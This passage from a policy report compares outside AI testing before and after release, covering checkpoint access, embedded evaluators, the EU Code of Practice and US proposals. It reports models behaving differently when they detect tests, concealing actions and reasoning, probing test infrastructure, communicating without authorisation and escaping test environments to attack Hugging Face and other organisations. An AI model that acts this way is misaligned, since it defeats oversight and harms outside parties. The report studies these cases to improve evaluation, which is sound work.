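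Either condition may fail earlier in training. For example, an early checkpoint might write openly about deceiving its graders, and later training might stop it from writing this without removing the tendency to deceive. Suppose evaluators would have a 20% chance of detecting scheming in each of five earlier checkpoints, but only a 2% chance in the final one. If these chances are independent, testing all six would find the scheming 68% of the time, compared with 2% for the final checkpoint alone. If the chance were 2% at every checkpoint, testing all six would find it only 11% of the time. Apollo thinks scheming is likely to be much easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain about this.

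It proposes three kinds of assessment, which need different access:

- In checkpoint evaluations, outsiders test intermediate checkpoints without seeing the training data. The developer can run the evaluators' tests for them, but direct access is better because it lets evaluators follow up on surprising results.
- In data inspections, outsiders examine the example answers, practice tasks and scoring that the developer used in training. They can then see whether the training rewarded bad behaviour, and whether the cause was one faulty dataset or a pressure that ran through hundreds of tasks.
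- In process reviews, the developer records each change it made during training and what prompted it. Apollo worries that a developer who keeps correcting suspicious-looking reasoning may end up teaching the model to hide it.

The main obstacle is that these assessments expose some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Training data is mostly valuable in bulk, so evaluators can study it on the developer's computers, with limits on how much data leaves them. But a person who learns a crucial training method can't unlearn it, and the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

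These assessments can proceed while training continues, so unlike tests of a final checkpoint, they need not delay a launch. That would remove one of developers' main objections to outside testing. Apollo plans to conduct such assessments and so has an interest in promoting them, but OpenAI's findings after the incident support Apollo's case. OpenAI examined a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that, as the run went on, agents probed their test infrastructure more often and serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common. An outsider who saw those trends in June could have raised the alarm, though OpenAI found them with monitors it had improved based on what it learned from the incident.

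### When a model detects a test

Deeper access also helps with evaluation awareness, which occurs when a model detects that it is in a test and behaves differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning as it worked and measured how often it took covert actions, meaning actions that it concealed. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

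An evaluator who relied on the unedited results would have underestimated the first rate by nearly half. The scenarios were artificial, so neither figure measures the rate in ordinary use. But the experiment shows that awareness of being tested affected the behaviour, and an evaluator with access only to prompts and answers could not have run that experiment.

A model may also detect a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, about eight times the 0.8% rate of stated awareness. Reading the chain of thought therefore isn't enough to detect this awareness. OpenAI has found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about the test situation as training progressed, and in May 2026 Apollo recorded its highest rate of evaluation awareness so far in Meta's Muse Spark.

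Evaluation awareness is especially troublesome when testers want to know what a model would do as well as what it can do. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy research group IAPS, argues that once models have dangerous abilities, knowing how they would behave matters as much as knowing what they can do. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the results can be useless for predicting its behavior outside tests.

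Testing after release has an advantage here because ordinary conversations are not tests and so contain fewer clues that could set off this behaviour. But the developer gets most of the benefit, since it can study many conversations along with the model's hidden reasoning. Unaffiliated testers see only their own conversations, and a deliberate attack on a public model may look as artificial to the model as a contracted evaluator's.

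Apollo wants evaluators to have the raw chain of thought, activations, permission to fine-tune, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to have any tool the developer uses to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. When Anthropic suppressed activations related to this awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misbehaviour became more common. Outsiders who test the same models without that tool may therefore get more favourable results than the company's own staff.

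### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Nolan reported that Anthropic would let outside evaluators examine its safety practices permanently (*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). Altman then promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

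Embedded evaluators can examine the controls around a model as well as the model itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends that they start with how a developer monitors the agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and how well the models are aligned. GovAI wants the work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate urgent findings. Both monitoring and the limits on agents failed in the Hugging Face incident.

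Anthropic began hosting embedded evaluators in October. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations in its pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
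| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Access to checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

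This is much deeper access than a connection to a final checkpoint, but Mowshowitz and other critics said it fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss a problem before anyone writes a report about it. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

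The dispute grew in December. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, saying that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers had warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

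Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) had warned in September against treating access as evidence. For example, Apollo set out to assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If there had been one attempt, and evaluators could see the records of only a random tenth of that use, they would have a 10% chance of finding it. Finding nothing would then be weak evidence for the claim, even after months of work inside the company.

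Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. What happened at OpenAI supports this. Its own team saw warning signs in May, but the people in charge of the response in July did not grasp their importance. An embedded evaluator could have seen the same signs with the same result, unless the evaluator could directly reach someone able to stop the tests.

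### Opening hidden versions after release

After launching a model, a developer could let vetted outsiders study some of these versions, such as the helpful-only version and old checkpoints, without the pressure of a launch date. Developers already make similar arrangements for other purposes. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models' hacking abilities, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes continuing security work with the two government institutes.

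Inspection after launch would suit questions that take a long time to answer, such as how an unwanted behavior developed during training. Old training methods are also less secret than current ones, so a developer might allow a deeper inspection after launch than before it. The findings could improve the next model, even if they came too late for the one being studied.

But a vetted outsider who works under an agreement is a contracted evaluator, no matter when the testing happens. The proposal would move some contracted testing later, and unaffiliated testers would still lack access. It also would not cover a model like OpenAI's research model unless the developer agreed to give access to models it never released.

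Giving more outsiders less-guarded versions also creates risks, both before and after release. OpenAI described a hacking test by Irregular in which someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. Every organisation that runs such tests needs an environment secure enough to contain the model.

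Defenders of public testing can also point out that unaffiliated testers examine the version most people use, with its real safeguards. That is the right version to test for how often ChatGPT harms its users. The hundredfold difference OpenAI measured suggests that results from an unguarded version could greatly exaggerate the danger from the public product. Such results are still needed to judge what would happen if the safeguards failed, but they don't measure how often they fail.

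This reply applies only to harm that comes through the released product. A model can also harm people during training or internal tests, when the developer may have switched off the public safeguards. Hugging Face was attacked under these conditions in July, mostly by a model that had no public users.

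## Dividing testing effort between the two stages

Most frontier models reach the public, so outsiders can test them both before and after release. Contracted evaluators, government institutes and donors have limited time and money, so they have to decide how much to spend on each stage.

### A rule for the next hour of testing

The rule below is only an illustration. It compares one extra hour of testing at each stage, for a single kind of flaw. Let m be the rate at which testers find such flaws after release, divided by the rate before it. Let u be the share of the harm that people can still avoid when a tester finds the flaw after release. Before release that share is 100%, provided the developer fixes the flaw in time. The later hour is therefore worth more only if

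m × u > 1

If a crowd finds flaws five times as fast, m is 5 and the break-even share is 20%. The table applies the rule to four cases with invented values.

| Flaw | m | u | m × u | Best place for the next hour | Hours before and after, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude chatbot | 5 | 95% | 4.75 | After | 17 and 83 |
| Privacy leak | 5 | 40% | 2 | After | 33 and 67 |
| Help with a biological weapon | 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 | Before | 95 and 5 |
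| Open-weight model that helps write malicious software | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | Before | 83 and 17 |

Any user can recognise an insult from a chatbot, and a single insult does little damage. The developer of a hosted chatbot can also correct the behaviour within days, so acting on the first complaints can still prevent nearly all the harm.

The privacy leak might be a chatbot that shows one user's conversations to another. Fixing the leak can't make a conversation secret again once a stranger has read it, but it protects the conversations that strangers haven't read. Where to spend the hour of testing therefore depends on how quickly the leak can spread. If an attacker could copy everything on the first day, u would fall close to zero and the hour should go before release.

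The crowd is also slower at testing in biology. Few people can judge a laboratory protocol, and filters hide what the model knows, so m may be below 1. One successful misuse could also do most of the harm before anyone reports the flaw.

Testers of an open-weight model can examine the parameters, which is why m is higher in the last row. But people who want to misuse the model keep their copies, so a discovery mainly helps others defend themselves. For accidents, most users would install a repaired version. If u were 60%, m × u would be 6, and the hour of testing should be spent after release.

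In the Grok case, X could have prevented up to 1.2 million of the estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women by acting on 2 January, which gives a rough upper estimate of two-thirds for u. But X waited and prevented none of those 1.2 million. The relevant u is the share of harm the developer will actually prevent, which can fall to zero if the developer is slow to act.

### Why both stages deserve some effort

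Testers find the easiest flaws first, so each extra hour at the same stage finds less. This is a reason to split the hours between the two stages, although the rule, applied strictly, would put them all at one. Suppose the nth hour at a stage finds 1/n as much as the first. The best division is then m × u hours after release for each hour before it, as shown in the last column of the table. Even the rude chatbot gets 17 hours before release, because the first few hours catch insults that any tester would meet.

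This calculation assumes that somebody can move hours between the stages, which isn't true of volunteers. Policy can move the time of contracted evaluators and government staff, along with grants and computing power. The public does its testing after release whether or not anyone plans for it. If the public already spends 1,000 hours looking for rudeness, another hour of testing after release will find very little, so all 100 of the movable hours should go to testing before release. A large public effort is therefore a reason to use paid time earlier, at least for flaws the public can find. Paid time after release is still valuable for work the public can't do, such as long studies of emotional reliance.

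The rule also assumes that developers act on what early testers tell them. If a developer acts on only half of those reports, an early hour is worth half as much, and the break-even share falls from 20% to 10%. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI overruled its uneasy testers when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

The rule also leaves out severity. Testers can use it to decide at which stage to look for a particular flaw, but not whether to spend an hour on rudeness or on pathogens. It counts only flaws, though outside testing also checks developers' claims and informs launch decisions. A model that stays inside the company has no post-release stage to compare.

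### How the EU Code of Practice divides the work

The European Union has set out the most detailed official division of testing between the two stages. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet those duties. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

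| | Before release (Appendices 3.4 and 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Qualified independent evaluators, in addition to the developer's own staff | An "adequate number" of independent evaluators, whom the developer selects by published criteria |
| Versions | Whatever the tests need, including a helpful-only version where appropriate | The most capable version on the market, and its counterpart with the fewest safeguards |
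| Depth | Where appropriate, chains of thought, activations and gradients | Chains of thought, where they exist |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods | Until the developer retires the model |
| Cost of access | The developer provides adequate computing budgets | Free to the evaluators |
| Exceptions | A similarly safe or safer model; no qualified evaluator found | A similarly safe or safer model |

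The exception for similarly safe models applies only if the new model scores no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. The reference model must have been through the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code came out. This makes it harder for a series of small improvements to go without outside testing, the danger Wallace and colleagues raised about open-weight releases.

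The other exception applies when a developer can't find qualified evaluators. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, developers could come to rely on this exception.

After release, the Code gives outsiders much more than a public account. They can test a helpful-only version, and the developer can't train its models on their tests without permission. It also can't sue them or close their accounts for testing or publishing, as long as they follow conditions such as protecting users' data and avoiding serious risks to public safety. The developer can't delay publication more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding, except in unusual cases, for example when the details would materially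 increase the risk.

These terms would remove several weaknesses of testing after release. Under the definitions used here, though, most of these evaluators would count as contracted, since they apply to the developer and accept its conditions. The access also covers only models on the market and versions of them with fewer safeguards, so it would not have included the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

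### How signatories comply

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list. If the Act applies to them, they must still comply with it and show their compliance in some other way.

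Nobody appears to have published a systematic account of how well signatories keep their commitments. The known testing windows suggest that practice falls short of the 20-day guideline. Of the windows that miclchen listed for models launched since the Code came out, only METR's for GPT-5 came close to 20 days. UK AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. These short windows don't prove a breach, because the Code gives 20 days as an example of an appropriate period and other evaluators may have had longer.

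*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission's first formal requests to the companies for information cover protection against security threats, independent external testing and monitoring after release, so they concern both stages. The Commission also acknowledged, Soares reported, that OpenAI had not filed a required report about an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

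The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission can get access to a model, appoint independent experts and open proceedings that may end in a fine. Staffing may limit how often it uses these powers. Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone, according to their statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

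### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The first big test of these powers concerns models that did harm during internal testing. The Commission is looking at the attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing, and at an incident in which an Anthropic model reached the internet during a test and broke into three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

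Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. They could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. On 6 December the Commission still said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to claim that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI,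 Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The Commission gave Soares a broader reading, arguing that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Apollo Research has argued that the Act applies once a company deploys a system, even internally. That reading fits a model that employees use for daily work better than it fits a hacking test. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concluded that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. But the exemption has limits. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, on medical AI, explains that testing in real-world conditions can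 bring a project within the Act. Live servers are real-world conditions, but OpenAI had not meant to test its models on them.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, two days before the break-in. If Sol was available in the EU by then, the exemption for testing before market placement may no longer have covered Sol, even if it still covered the research model that did most of the damage.

The dispute has a limited effect on ordinary pre-release access, because a developer that wants to sell a model in the EU must assess its risks before launch, and the Commission can check afterwards whether it did. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market. If the narrow reading prevails, models that never enter the market will remain largely outside the Act, and outsiders will see them only when developers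 allow it.

### American laws and proposals

The United States does not divide testing between the two stages as the EU does. Most of the state and federal measures on independent evaluation that Kalkar and colleagues survey either put evaluations on a fixed schedule or create a list of approved evaluators. The table also includes the White House's agreement with developers, Amodei's proposals and CAISI's testing.

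| Measure | Status | What it provides | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary; signed September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | The whole company, with no test tied to a launch |
| Amodei's plan | Proposed November 2026 | Compulsory outside testing and embedded evaluators; government power to block risky training | Mainly before release, including training and internal use |
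| CAISI's testing | By agreement for unreleased models | Government tests of abilities and safeguards | Both stages |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 | By the calendar |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Official designation for evaluators; a register of auditors | Neither, since no developer has to undergo an evaluation |
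| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A pilot with up to five approved evaluators | Voluntary checks of AI systems |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Assessments every six months by licensed evaluators | By the calendar |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft June 2026 | Audits twice a year by evaluators that CAISI licenses | By the calendar |

Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the Accord's auditor deadline. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after that deadline, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check against.

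Amodei's plan, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, would do the most to strengthen testing before release. It includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators could use that time to study models with no launch date. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage.

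Audits on a fixed schedule work poorly when developers release models often. If launches fall at random, the average time between a launch and the next audit is six months with annual audits, or three months with audits twice a year. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so an annual auditor might not examine a model until after its successor was released. Auditors could examine unreleased models during their visits, but none of the enacted state laws requires an outside test before a particular launch.

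Brundage and colleagues propose a schedule that would suit this pace better. Auditors would periodically review in depth the things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated checks would monitor the public model's behavior for changes. Audit findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held.

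Some of these measures give companies a reason to volunteer. In Connecticut, a company that passes an approved evaluation can use it as supporting evidence in a civil case. The Great American AI Act would also protect evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This might encourage frank reports, but it would leave people with little recourse against careless ones.

### Staged release as a middle stage

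A developer can release a model in stages instead of going straight from a few evaluators to the whole public. It might start with vetted users, widen access as monitoring results come in, or delay publishing the parameters. The Code lists staged release among its examples of safety measures.

Releasing a model to fewer people first doesn't by itself prevent much harm. Suppose the public would take 10 days to find a flaw and the developer would take 3 more to fix it. If a random tenth of the public gets the model first, they do a tenth of the harm each day but take 100 days to find the flaw, so the harm before discovery is the same. Only the harm during the repair falls, from 3 days' worth of harm at full release to 0.3, which reduces the total from 13 days' worth to 10.3.

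Vetting early users makes a much bigger difference than limiting their number. If that tenth consists of people who are ten times as likely to report a flaw and a tenth as likely to cause harm, they find it in 10 days while doing 1% of the harm. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Several developers used vetted access in 2026, including Anthropic for its Mythos models, OpenAI in its programme for trusted defenders, and Z.ai in the two weeks before it published GLM-5.3's weights. Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic had also offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos.

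Vetted users may not test the model itself. Defenders used Mythos Preview to find thousands of vulnerabilities in other people's software, which is valuable but provides little evidence about flaws in the model. Defenders are also unlikely to notice emotional reliance or bad legal advice. A vetted stage works as testing only if some participants have the time and permission to examine the model, and if the developer will stop the rollout when they find something serious. A promised release date, like Moonshot's for the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, makes stopping harder.

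The middle stage is most useful for the open-weight model and the privacy leak, because both can cause irreversible damage. Biological assistance still needs testing before anyone outside gets the model, though vetted biologists could later check whether the safeguards block legitimate research.

### What testing after release needs in order to work

Most discoveries of flaws are wasted if they don't reach someone who can fix them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Many of the AI researchers they consulted did not know that these systems existed or which one to use. Three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields.

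People who report flaws want a short form, but developers want enough detail to reproduce the problem. To repair a flaw, developers need to know the model, its version, and how and where the person accessed it, but most forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even for someone trying to report it.

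Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting AI flaws, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The first questions classify the flaw, and the answers determine which other questions appear. Only six fields are required. One submission can go to several developers, security coordinators and databases, which is useful because flaws often affect more than one company's models, as Gray Swan's contest showed. People can also download the finished report and send it themselves.

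A form doesn't prevent testers' accounts from being banned because of their tests. Testers need research accounts with higher usage limits and protection from automatic bans, ideally with the safe harbour that Longpre proposed earlier. Measure 3.5 comes close to this for systemic risks, but someone studying bad medical advice or biased hiring may have no such protection.

Testers also need the model to stay the same while they study it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change the model, the software around it and its settings. If a developer replaces a hosted version during a study, nobody can repeat the results or tell whether a repair worked. Developers could keep old versions available to researchers for a fixed period. Researchers can already keep old versions of open-weight models by downloading them. The Code's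 monitoring duties don't guarantee access to old versions, because they end when a developer retires a model.

Some evidence is missing because the organisations that use AI don't have it either. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system. When the state auditor asked for that data, the agency failed to provide it reliably or on time. Contracts for public services could require developers to supply such data.

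Free access saves testers money but doesn't pay them for their time. The public will look for amusing failures without pay, but a six-month study of how a chatbot affects lonely users needs paid researchers and volunteers. A common fund like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose could pay for such work, and for repeat tests after a developer announces a fix.

The last requirement is a duty to respond. The Code limits how long a developer can delay publication, but its disclosure rule sets no deadline for the repair. Signatories must restrict or withdraw the model or add safeguards if a systemic risk becomes unacceptable, but they decide for themselves whether it has. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the company would document its response to each serious finding. The evaluator would then test again and check that the repair had not broken anything else. Unresolved disputes would stay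 visible in the record.

A complaint to a regulator can add pressure. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes an online tool that anyone can use to report an alleged breach of the Act. In Grok's case, a faster response of this kind would have helped more than another discovery.

### What developers, evaluators and civil society want

Developers mostly want to protect their secrets and launch dates, and they want reports they can act on. They also have views on when governments should step in. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic suggested to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, with a threshold of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The harms people commonly report after release would rarely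 come near that threshold.

Evaluators who work on catastrophic risks ask for time and deep access before release, and for control over what they publish. They increasingly want to see training and internal use too, so several have become embedded evaluators. Unaffiliated testers need some of the same freedoms, but a stable account and a developer that responds to them would help them more than an invitation to test two weeks before launch.

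Kalkar and colleagues object that most American proposals concentrate on developers' models and catastrophes. They want evaluators to examine AI where people use it and to keep checking after deployment. The same model might need an independent evaluation when it screens job applicants but none when it drafts emails. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that carry out evaluations and would gain from a wider remit, but the argument is sound for harms that depend on the setting.

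Other advocates care more about enforcement. According to Soares, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute wrote that requests for information are necessary but can't enforce the AI Act by themselves. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office already has the legal powers but lacks resources and political backing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned that a developer can respond to a market restriction by shutting down one model and switching to another. He wants regulators to spell out which precautions they can demand, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has solved a safety problem.

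Surveys suggest the American public would accept some delay. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% favoured compulsory independent safety standards even if AI development slowed. The pollsters didn't ask people to choose between testing before and after release.

Much of the disagreement arises because the groups have different harms in mind. Someone worried about pathogens expects almost none of the harm to be avoidable after release (u is close to zero), while most of the harm from unfair hiring software can still be avoided then. Both groups can be right about where the next hour of testing should go for the harm that worries them. However, both kinds of testing need the same small pool of skilled evaluators, and the case for using them before release is stronger for severe risks, because volunteers cannot do that work later.
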